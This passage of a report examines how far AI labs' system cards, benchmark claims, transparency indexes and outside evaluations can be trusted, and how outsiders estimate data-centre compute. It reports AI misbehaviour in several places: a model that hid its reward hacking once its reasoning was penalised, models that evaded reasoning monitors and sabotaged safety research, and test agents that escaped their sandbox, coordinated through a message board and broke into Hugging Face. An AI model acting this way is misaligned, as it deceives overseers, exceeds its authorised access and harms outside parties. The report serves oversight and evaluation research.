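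OpenAI may have been right, because a model can answer written questions better than a virologist and still be little help to a novice who has never worked in a laboratory. But OpenAI did not make that argument in the report or state what scores would have led to the opposite conclusion. If OpenAI would have drawn the same conclusion from any plausible scores, the scores did not support that conclusion.

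Stein-Perlman found the same gap at Anthropic and DeepMind. Anthropic published thresholds for many of its biological tests but mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant or which tests mattered most. DeepMind's results on hacking were low enough to suggest that its conclusion was correct, but it did not say what results would have changed that conclusion.

Stein-Perlman also argues that labs are poor at elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, and so underestimate their models. A lab might withhold a useful tool or count a badly formatted answer as wrong, while a determined user would fix both problems. He admits that he cherry-picked his examples, because the labs publish too little for a systematic study. The examples show that the problem occurs but not how often.

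Later reports dealt with part of this. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on July 9, treats all three models in the family, including the cheapest, as High risk for both biology and hacking. OpenAI now argues that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk in these areas, and no longer has to argue that the models are too weak to be dangerous. Readers therefore need to know how OpenAI tested the safeguards and how much remaining risk it considers acceptable. For AI self-improvement, OpenAI still relies on the models being below the threshold.

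Google's reports have changed too. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, counted 17 pages in the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 122 in the card for Anthropic's Claude 4 models. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long and has separate sections on elicitation, outside testing, and whether the model recognizes tests and deliberately underperforms.

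### A detailed card with a reassuring headline

A longer system card gives a lab more room to disclose bad news but can also make that news easier to hide. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research center Simula, compares the 2026 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google.

Outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results in the card. Some depended on Anthropic's own testing software or on very large computing budgets, and others on settings the company did not offer to the public. For a time, outsiders could not run the models. Within days of Fable 5's public release in June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, and the company shut both models down for everyone. During the shutdown, outsiders had to rely heavily on the card to learn what the models could do.

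Simula also found unfavorable results in the body of the card that the headline did not reflect. The UK's AI Security Institute had found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research by working against attempts to test it. The model and its safeguards had also become worse at resisting hidden malicious instructions and at handling conversations about self-harm. Simula considered this mismatch the clearest sign that Anthropic had presented the model more favorably than the evidence justified.

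Anthropic did publish these results, and anyone who read the whole card could find them. Simula credits Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI and Google about contamination (when a model has seen test answers during training), although Anthropic had stopped publishing some details it used to include. The researchers found similar regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

One disclosure was that Anthropic had added a safeguard that reduces the model's performance on certain advanced tasks without telling the user. An outside tester who didn't know about the safeguard could mistake its effect for a limit of the model.

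### Grades for whole companies

Two regular surveys grade developers on much more than a single system card. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, including how they obtain data, how much computing power they use, how they test their models and how people use them.

The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points, Google's by six, Anthropic's by five, and Meta's by half.

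The drop from 58 probably overstates the decline in transparency. Wan and colleagues replaced many of the indicators and added less transparent companies. In 2024 every company had submitted a report written for the index, whereas in 2025 the researchers had to gather information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic. But some of the decline was real, because AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, had disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

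The companies' scores fit the theory that sources disclose more when their audience can penalize them for withholding information. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, which can ask questions before they sign a contract. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so even well-documented test results are hard to interpret.

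The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses how responsibly companies behave as well as how much they publish. For the July edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to June 3.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | B- |
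| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | D- |

The three leading labs all scored higher on information sharing than overall. The experts were much harsher about plans for controlling extremely capable future systems, and gave no company more than a D+.

These grades are informed opinions, and the experts could weight the indicators within each area as they liked. Some indicators measure something other than openness. A company's grade for information sharing depends partly on whether it answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could therefore lose credit for disagreeing with that call, however much it publishes.

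The two surveys can rate the same company very differently. DeepSeek and Alibaba were in the same middle group as Anthropic and OpenAI for transparency, but far below them for safety. A company can publish a lot about how it built a model and very little about the model's dangers.

### Reports that came late or never

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025. On April 9, Fortune (2025) reported that the company still had not published a model card, apparently breaking promises to the US government and international bodies. In 2023 Google had agreed that such reports should cover safety tests, significant limitations, effects on society and the results of attempts to make the model misbehave. Google then published a 17-page card for what it called a "preview" of the model. It promised a detailed technical report only after the 2.5 series became generally available, which shows that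 a lab can delay the full report on a widely used model for months by calling it a preview.

Other developers published less. In its July 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute found no system card for xAI's Grok 3 and no safety tests in DeepSeek's 22-page report on R1. Meta wrote that it had tested Llama 4 for biological, chemical and hacking risks but gave no results. Meta therefore had unpublished results, but outsiders couldn't tell whether xAI or DeepSeek had any. Meta and xAI have since released fuller safety frameworks, according to the institute's 2026 index.

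On March 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the more powerful GPT-5.4 Pro, but published a system card only for Thinking. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Pro was probably the best model in the world for many dangerous tasks, including biological research and planning cyberattacks. The post first traced the problem to GPT-5.2 Pro, then added that OpenAI's Pro models had lacked system cards since at least o3-pro, released in 2025.

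The post's evidence doesn't fully support its title. Outsiders could tell that OpenAI had published no safety tests of Pro, but not whether it had run any. Still, a system card for the weaker model cannot show that Pro is safe.

Sometimes a lab announces a model first and explains its safety later. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Google's new model on September 30 as "rolling out soon", and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) followed 13 days later. This delay does little harm if customers also have to wait for the model, but people who formed their opinion on the day of the announcement had only the sales pitch to go on.

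### What the law requires labs to publish

Most of the earlier promises were voluntary. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. A system card can serve as this report. The largest developers must also publish a safety framework, summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. Developers may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details if they describe what they removed and why. The law may not cover a case like GPT-5.4 Pro if Pro counts as the same model with more time to reason rather than as a substantially modified one.

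The Future of Life Institute lists New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the other state laws that are in force or due to take effect. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but under the voluntary code of practice that accompanies it, developers send their main safety report to regulators.

According to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed more than 150 documents to see how well 13 developers reported what happens after release, such as how people use the models and what goes wrong, and found uneven progress. The Partnership on AI report also warns that new laws and commitments increasingly focus on confidential disclosure. Labs may put more in a confidential report than in a public one because they don't have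 to worry about competitors, but researchers and forecasters who can't see it don't benefit.

A duty to publish also doesn't ensure accuracy. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), which concerns training data, argues that existing privacy and consumer agencies probably lack the expertise to investigate misleading disclosures. It recommends that legislators either require only disclosures that can be verified or create the means to verify them. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the ban can be enforced only if someone discovers that a statement is false or misleading.

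### What only the lab could have told anyone

For all their faults, system cards contain facts that no outsider could have discovered. Google's October 2026 report has one of the best examples.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text to catch misbehavior such as reward hacking, in which a model in training takes a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly. In one training run, Google accidentally penalized the model's written reasoning for such shortcuts. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) reproduces Google's account of the result. During training, words associated with cheating became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

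The model was cheating more and hiding it, but anyone who judged it by its reasoning would have thought it was cheating less. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty therefore probably caused the change, although Google compared only two runs.

This was a small experiment that did not contribute to any product, and it supports Google's policy of not penalizing what models write in their reasoning. Admitting the mistake therefore did the company little harm. But outsiders don't see Google's internal training runs, and other developers could make the same mistake without noticing.

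OpenAI has made more damaging admissions about models it sells. Its November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, reports that in some tests the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It also showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. Customers and regulators rely on monitoring, so OpenAI had an obvious reason not to disclose these findings. Signs that the model detects tests also make the card's other test results less reliable.

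According to *Overview*, an online guide to Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described the model as its best aligned, meaning that it did what its developers intended more reliably than earlier ones, but also as the one that posed the greatest risk from misalignment. Destructive actions had fallen from 25 percent to 0.8 percent in two generations. Few people outside Anthropic could check that improvement because most outsiders could not use the model.

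Labs choose which admissions to make, but without system cards the public would know even less about these problems.

### What an audit of documents misses

Auditors can establish that a claim is checkable without finding out whether it is true, so a lab that wrote detailed, specific falsehoods could do well in all of these studies. Chaudhury's result doesn't show how many of the 13 or so verifiable claims are true. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it "must assume official reports are truthful", which it calls a significant limitation. It also has trouble distinguishing a company with poor safety practices from one that describes good practices poorly.

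Even an honest result may describe a different model from the one people use if the lab kept training after the test. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) therefore notes when a company says it ran its final safety tests on the released version.

Someone has to repeat a test to learn whether a claim is true, but outside testers' reports also have gaps. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omit crucial context, such as the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model.

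Auditors are also limited to what someone wrote down. They can notice that a card lacks a section on hacking because hacking is on their checklist, but they can't discover an incident that the lab never recorded or an unreleased model that has no card. Nobody reading Google's earlier reports could have noticed that the training run with the misplaced penalty was missing.

An audit of a system card can miss a capability because nobody has yet devised a test for it. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which could help a model hide its intentions from a monitor. The test that revealed this did not exist when Google released the model, so even the most thorough auditor would not have noticed its absence from the system card.

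## Independent tests and estimates compared with what the labs report

When outsiders repeat a well-known test on a released model, they usually get about the same score as the lab. The clearest evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. It compared the labs' published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions, with the scores from its own runs.

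For each developer, Epoch chose the strongest model released between 2023 and 2025 that it had tested itself. It then calculated whether each lab's score differed from Epoch's by more than chance would explain. The standard error in the table is the typical size of the chance error in Epoch's score.

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
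| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 |

Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used one from an outside evaluator that Mistral had endorsed.

None of the eight differences was statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. But this method could only detect large exaggerations, of about four to six points or more. The seven labs that reported their own scores gave figures 1.1 points higher than Epoch's on average, a gap that chance could easily produce.

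Labs have good reason to report their GPQA Diamond scores honestly, because anyone with access to a released model can repeat the test. They have less reason to be honest when few people can repeat a test, or when the model they tested isn't the one they sell.

### o3 and Llama 4

In December 2024 OpenAI demonstrated o3, then unreleased, on FrontierMath, Epoch's set of unpublished math problems. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised* quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, as saying that o3 scored over 25 percent in "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that it could use a lot of computing power on each answer. The next-best model had scored 2 percent. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. In Epoch's own test, published on April 18 according to *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025), the released model scored about 10 percent.

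Gizmotechguru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025) reports that Epoch suggested several innocent explanations. OpenAI might have surrounded the model with better software or let it use more computing power, and Epoch had used a newer version of the problem set. The model had also changed. An OpenAI employee said the company had tuned the released o3 differently. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs reasoning tests, also found it much weaker than the December version.

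OpenAI's published December results had included a lower figure that matched what Epoch later found, but the 25 percent figure got most of the attention. For four months, no outsider could buy access to the model to test it.

OpenAI had also paid for the test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 of the problems and could see their solutions, except for a planned set of 50 whose solutions Epoch would withhold. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who contributed problems hadn't known about it. Epoch admitted it should have been more open. Still, it later published a score far below OpenAI's headline figure, which it probably wouldn't have done if it were protecting the company.

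The Llama 4 case also involved two versions of a model. LMArena runs a public leaderboard based on votes from people who compare answers from two unnamed chatbots. In April 2025 Meta entered an "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation. This version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Many people assumed it was the model Meta had released. When LMArena tested the version the public could download, it ranked below several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AINews reports.

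Meta had labeled the variant correctly, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not expressly forbid customized models. LMArena replied that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had optimized the model to please human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena then changed its rules and published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could judge the answers themselves.

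Meta denied a separate allegation that it had published test results from an internal version of Llama 4. But Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results, as Forlini recalls in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). Meta's GPQA score for Maverick exceeded Epoch's by 2.8 points, more than any other reported score in the table, but that is only one standard error, so no one could have detected fudging from the table alone.

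### How one model gets several scores

Tests of the same model can produce very different results. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The company's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which created the test, recorded both that score and a score of 62.7 percent.

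The difference came from the harness, which The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes as the software around a model that controls its tools and what it remembers. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The other harness, the provider adapter, uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condense long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each level of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before acting.

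| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

An honest tester could therefore report anything from 17.5 to 99.9 percent for the same model. Effort changed the score a lot with the standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter.

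The standard harness is better for comparing models from different labs, because it tests every model under the same conditions. The adapter may tell a business more if it plans to build on OpenAI's features. The higher score is more than marketing, and even the lower one is impressive. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7%*, reports that every frontier model scored below 1 percent when ARC Prize launched the test earlier that year.

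OpenAI also changed several other scores in its announcement after publishing it. Forlini found the changes by comparing archived copies of the page.

| Score in OpenAI's announcement | First version, September 3 | Later that day | September 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
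| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, so for several hours the post made Astra look twice as reliable as before. The math scores also briefly made Astra's lead over Anthropic's model look larger. Other changes favored competitors, raising two Anthropic models' scores on a health test by between one and two points.

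OpenAI told Forlini that most scores vary by a few points depending on the checkpoint (a saved version of the model), the software around it and the particular run. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads research on testing at the data company Snorkel AI, considered late changes normal but wanted companies to state what they had changed. In one case, OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a hacking test from 5.5 to 11.5 percent, then considered reversing the change because the higher score came from a level of reasoning effort that it did not sell.

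Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy suggested the less innocent possibility that labs rerun tests under different conditions and keep the best result. A lab can gain a little this way without making a false statement. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. OpenAI's post did disclose that its scores were "the maximum at any effort". That may explain why an early draft gave Astra 98.6 percent on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's figure for maximum effort, while the published post used the higher figure from a lower effort setting.

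A lab can also choose which tests to mention. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* notes that OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional work. The omission matters because OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence partly by economically valuable work.

### How seldom two parties report the same result

Most published scores never receive this kind of attention. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 tests from leaderboards, developers' reports and researchers' contributions. The results covered 49,865 pairs of a model and a test, and for 98.2 percent of those pairs only one party had reported a score.

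That party was often an outsider. Developers were the only source for about 15 percent of results on agentic tests, in which a model carries out a task over many steps, but less than 1 percent on safety tests. So the 98.2 percent figure means few scores have a second source, which is a problem for outside testers' results as well as labs' claims.

Repeating a test is difficult without knowing how the first tester ran it. Reuel and colleagues looked for basic settings, such as the maximum length of an answer and the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. At least one was missing in 96.5 percent of cases. For agentic tests, they also looked for the plan the tester followed and the limits on the model's work, and never found either. For 180 pairs that both a developer and an outsider had reported, the outsiders gave 16.6 percent of the basic settings on average, and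 the developers gave none.

Reuel and colleagues give two very different rates for how often scores disagree when more than one party reports them. Among all pairs with more than one reporting party, 7.2 percent had scores that differed by more than 5 percent. Among the 181 groups of results in which several organizations had used the same metric, 94 (51.9 percent) exceeded that threshold. The rate therefore depends heavily on how one groups the results, and neither figure is a good estimate for the thousands of scores that have only one source.

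Scores can also differ by chance, without anyone having made a mistake, and the five-point threshold doesn't account for this. If two testers worked independently and each score had a standard error of 2.5 points, roughly what Epoch had on GPQA, their scores would differ by more than five points about 16 percent of the time even if they had done everything the same way.

These results are consistent with Epoch's more reassuring comparison, which covered eight prominent models on a single test with a simple format. Reuel and colleagues included many kinds of tests, and scores on agentic tests depend much more on the harness.

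### Measuring progress across many tests

Some outside testers try to measure overall ability, which helps when labs switch to new tests or stop reporting old ones. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale has no natural unit, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

Of the two disputed models, Llama 4 Maverick scores 133 on the index, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and nearly 12 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only model that had beaten Meta's experimental version on the leaderboard. The released o3 scores 147, which made it the strongest public model at the time. OpenAI's early FrontierMath figure had overstated the performance customers would get, but OpenAI was right that it had a leading model.

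Epoch's index is less useful for ranking models of similar strength. In data from September 1, 2026, Claude Fable 5 was first with 162.5, but its 90 percent interval ran from 159.3 to 165.8 and included the scores of the next three models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. GPT-6 Astra came out two days later, and OpenAI called it the world's most intelligent model. According to the software company MindStudio, Astra then took first place on the index, which supports OpenAI's claim, though a single number is limited evidence.

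For forecasters, the trend may matter more than the ranking. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models that reason at length before answering appeared. Models without this kind of reasoning had improved by 6 points a year. At the faster rate, a gain equal to the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 takes about 17 months. Epoch's trend line reaches 169 in early December 2026, and its 90 percent interval for a new leading model at that date runs from 165 to 175. Forecasters can test that prediction against each new release without trusting any lab's launch announcement.

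METR times skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks, then estimates the task length, in human working time, at which a model has a 50% chance of success. This length, called the model's time horizon, is easier to interpret than an index score. However, measuring the strongest models requires very long tasks, which are expensive to create and to time.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models for customers, runs its own tests and combines the results into an index. Government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, focus on dangerous abilities and safeguards. They can sometimes test a model before release, but the public may learn the result only from the lab. For example, the institute's finding that Anthropic's Mythos 5 was more likely to compromise safety research appeared in Anthropic's system card.

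### Estimating computing power

Outsiders can also estimate how much computing power a company has, even if they can't use its models. Data centers are large buildings that need permits, electricity and cooling, and chip makers publish sales figures. This evidence can reveal plans that a company hasn't announced and help forecasters judge how large a model it could train.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers find AI data centers through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. They recognize one by its cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substation. In the United States, operators usually need an air quality permit for diesel generators, and the application may give the number of generators, the owner and the building plans.

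The size and number of cooling units show how much heat a building can remove, and therefore roughly how much power its computers can use. Dividing that power by the amount each chip needs, including its share of the servers and networking, gives the number of chips. Epoch then converts this count into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed.

The true cooling capacity could in theory be twice or half what Epoch's model predicts, but in practice the model has been more accurate. At a Google site in Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers and estimated 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the capacity in a permit. Where Epoch could compare the model with another estimate, the model's result was between 77 and 118 percent of that estimate. Epoch had adjusted the model to fit some of these cases, so they are not a completely fair test. Epoch expects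 its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 percent of the time.

Mistakes can be larger when researchers misidentify the equipment. Epoch's model once gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts for a single Microsoft building in Wisconsin because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. They caught the error because the figure was unrealistic for a building of that size, but a smaller error of the same kind could go undetected.

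### Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centers. Huawei is China's biggest developer of AI chips, but US export controls have kept its chips slower and less efficient than Nvidia's. The estimate has four main steps:

1. Satellite images showed three groups of nearly identical buildings. One group had little cooling equipment, so Cottier and Bye excluded it as unlikely to hold many AI chips. That left four finished buildings.
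2. The cooling equipment implied that these four could supply 286 megawatts to their computers. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reduces this to about 216 megawatts, because only 76 percent of the server racks in the area were reportedly in use. Three of the buildings were already operating, with about 170 megawatts.
3. Epoch used its estimates of Huawei's chip sales, and assumed a four-month delay between sale and installation, to work out which chips the buildings held. It arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.
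4. Huawei's disclosures suggest that a 910C is about 0.76 times as fast as an H100. The site therefore had the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s.

Three signs suggested that the buildings were operating. One image showed what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower, others had colored smears where the fans were turning, and cars were parked outside one of the buildings.

The 90 percent interval for Horinger's capacity runs from 36,000 to 141,000, so the top is almost four times the bottom. The central estimate is about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world. If the figure for Colossus 2 is accurate, the interval corresponds to between 3 and 12 percent. An outsider can therefore be fairly confident that Colossus 2 is far larger, even without a precise figure for Horinger.

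Cottier and Bye also checked whether their answer was plausible. Horinger would have needed 11 percent of all the 910C chips Huawei had sold in time to be installed there, which is a large share for one site but possible. The check is only partial because the sales figures are Epoch's own estimates, and Cottier and Bye had already used them to reach their answer.

The comparison covers only two sites, so it can't show how much computing power China has in total. Cottier and Bye thought two other Chinese data centers might match or slightly exceed Horinger, and many smaller ones receive less attention. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of China's data center capacity, which includes ordinary computing, differ by a factor of 15. Epoch estimates that its data center database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing power,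 but considers anything from 30 to 79 percent plausible.

### From buildings to labs

It is harder to tell how much computing power a particular lab uses. Labs rent much of it from companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. Satellite images of a data center don't show which customers use it, and the rental contracts are often secret.

Official disclosures help outsiders estimate how much computing power a lab has. OpenAI published the total power capacity of its data centers, and Epoch AI converted this into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that the conversion assumes the chips OpenAI added each year resembled the mix Nvidia was selling. The estimate is not independent of OpenAI's own statement, but it turned a figure in megawatts into one that forecasters could compare with those of other companies. Epoch is less certain about Anthropic.

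Chip sales provide another check because they limit the total computing power that labs can have. Epoch's sales database, which draws on financial reports and analysts' estimates, put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. If a single lab had claimed to have 10 million H100-equivalents then, the claim would have been hard to believe.

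The labs' technical documents are of limited help. Hugging Face looked for evidence of which chips developers had used and found none for at least 40 percent of leading models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using satellite images alongside permits and company statements, and suggests that the images could one day help governments verify international agreements on AI.

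These estimates show a company's capacity but not how the company uses it, because a data center looks the same from above whether it is training a new model, answering customers' questions or running AI systems that do research inside the lab.

### Where outside tests fall short

Most outside testers can use only released models, so their indexes can lag behind the real frontier. The lag grows when a lab withholds its best model.

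Outside testers may also get lower scores from a model than the lab can. ARC Prize's best score for Astra would have been 37 points lower if it had used only its standard harness. Such an underestimate would be harmless in a comparison of chatbots but serious in a test of whether a model can design a weapon. A lab wants a high score for an ability it advertises, so its figure is likely to be near the most that a customer could achieve. On a dangerous task, a determined outsider may well get a model to do more than the lab did.

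Independent testing can be expensive. At the prices ARC Prize lists, the twelve runs in its table cost almost $360,000 in total. Few universities or journalists could afford to repeat them, so an outside result may also go unchecked.

Testers depend on the labs for money as well as access. Five frontier labs sponsor ARC Prize, which has tried to protect its independence by using hidden test questions and having a panel of academics audit its work. It published Astra's lower score on the day of the launch. Hidden questions also prevent a lab from training a model on the answers, which is hard to rule out with a public test such as GPQA.

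Good tests don't stay useful for long. Every model failed ARC-AGI-3 at first, but within about six months the top score was nearly perfect. Once several models score close to 100 percent, the test can no longer show which is best or how quickly they are improving, and outsiders have to build another.

Behavior is harder to test than ability because a model may recognize that someone is testing it. In its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described a new test that measures whether a model goes beyond its authorized target when a task is difficult or impossible. The test is based on the break-in at Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its target 48 percent of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI both built the test and reported the results. Astra may have been better behaved, but a model that behaved well only because it recognized the test would have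 gotten the same score.

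## The 2026 agent incidents: who found out what, and when

OpenAI built its new test for Astra because its models had already attacked a real company. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all acknowledged that AI agents had entered or misused outside systems without anyone at the lab intending it. An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. In several of these cases, someone outside the lab had separate evidence of the same events, so readers can compare it with the lab's account. They can seldom make that kind of comparison with a system card.

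### How OpenAI found out about the Hugging Face break-in

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the test in isolated virtual computers without direct internet access and turned off the safeguards that stop its public models from hacking. The agents could still install software from a shared internal service, and they escaped through it.

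On August 26 OpenAI published a technical report with a dated list of events. The table combines it with Hugging Face's own announcement.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| April 20 | An agent stored a file of its own on the shared service | No sign that anyone noticed |
| May 12 | An agent left a note there asking other agents for a missing file, and the service gradually became a message board | No sign that anyone noticed |
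| May 26 | Agents used the service to reach the internet | Around this time, one OpenAI team saw message board activity and forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert | OpenAI's responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, and advised that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | OpenAI investigated after agents had crashed the service | Responders found that agents had taken control of the service, but the leaders in charge did not grasp the importance of the message board |
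| July 11 | Agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers | Neither company, at first |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced the break-in | Hugging Face did not know whose agents were responsible |
| July 17 | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data was affected | OpenAI did not suspect its own models |
| July 19 | A second security alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents | OpenAI saw no link to Hugging Face |
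| July 20 | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about stolen passwords it had found | Both companies realized they were investigating the same incident |
| July 21 | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | The public |

In a conversation on July 20, OpenAI and Hugging Face established that OpenAI's agents were behind the intrusion at Hugging Face. OpenAI had found Hugging Face login credentials among the agents' files and wanted Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because the intruder had taken them. It had also found the address of OpenAI's shared service in its evidence, so it might eventually have identified OpenAI without help.

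OpenAI took nine days, counting from July 11, to discover the incident, and disclosed it one day later. Hugging Face noticed much sooner. The intrusion took place mostly over a weekend, and in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published the following Thursday, Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the intruder earlier that week. It had reported the attack to law enforcement but could not tell whether the attacker was using a commercial model with its safeguards broken or a freely downloadable one.

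OpenAI already monitored some models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. It was slower partly because it had concentrated this monitoring on staff who used models to write code, rather than on tests and training. The July 19 alert was also somewhat lucky, because it came from agents' actions against OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI describes as separate from the chain of events that led to Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on July 13, that alert would not have gone off.

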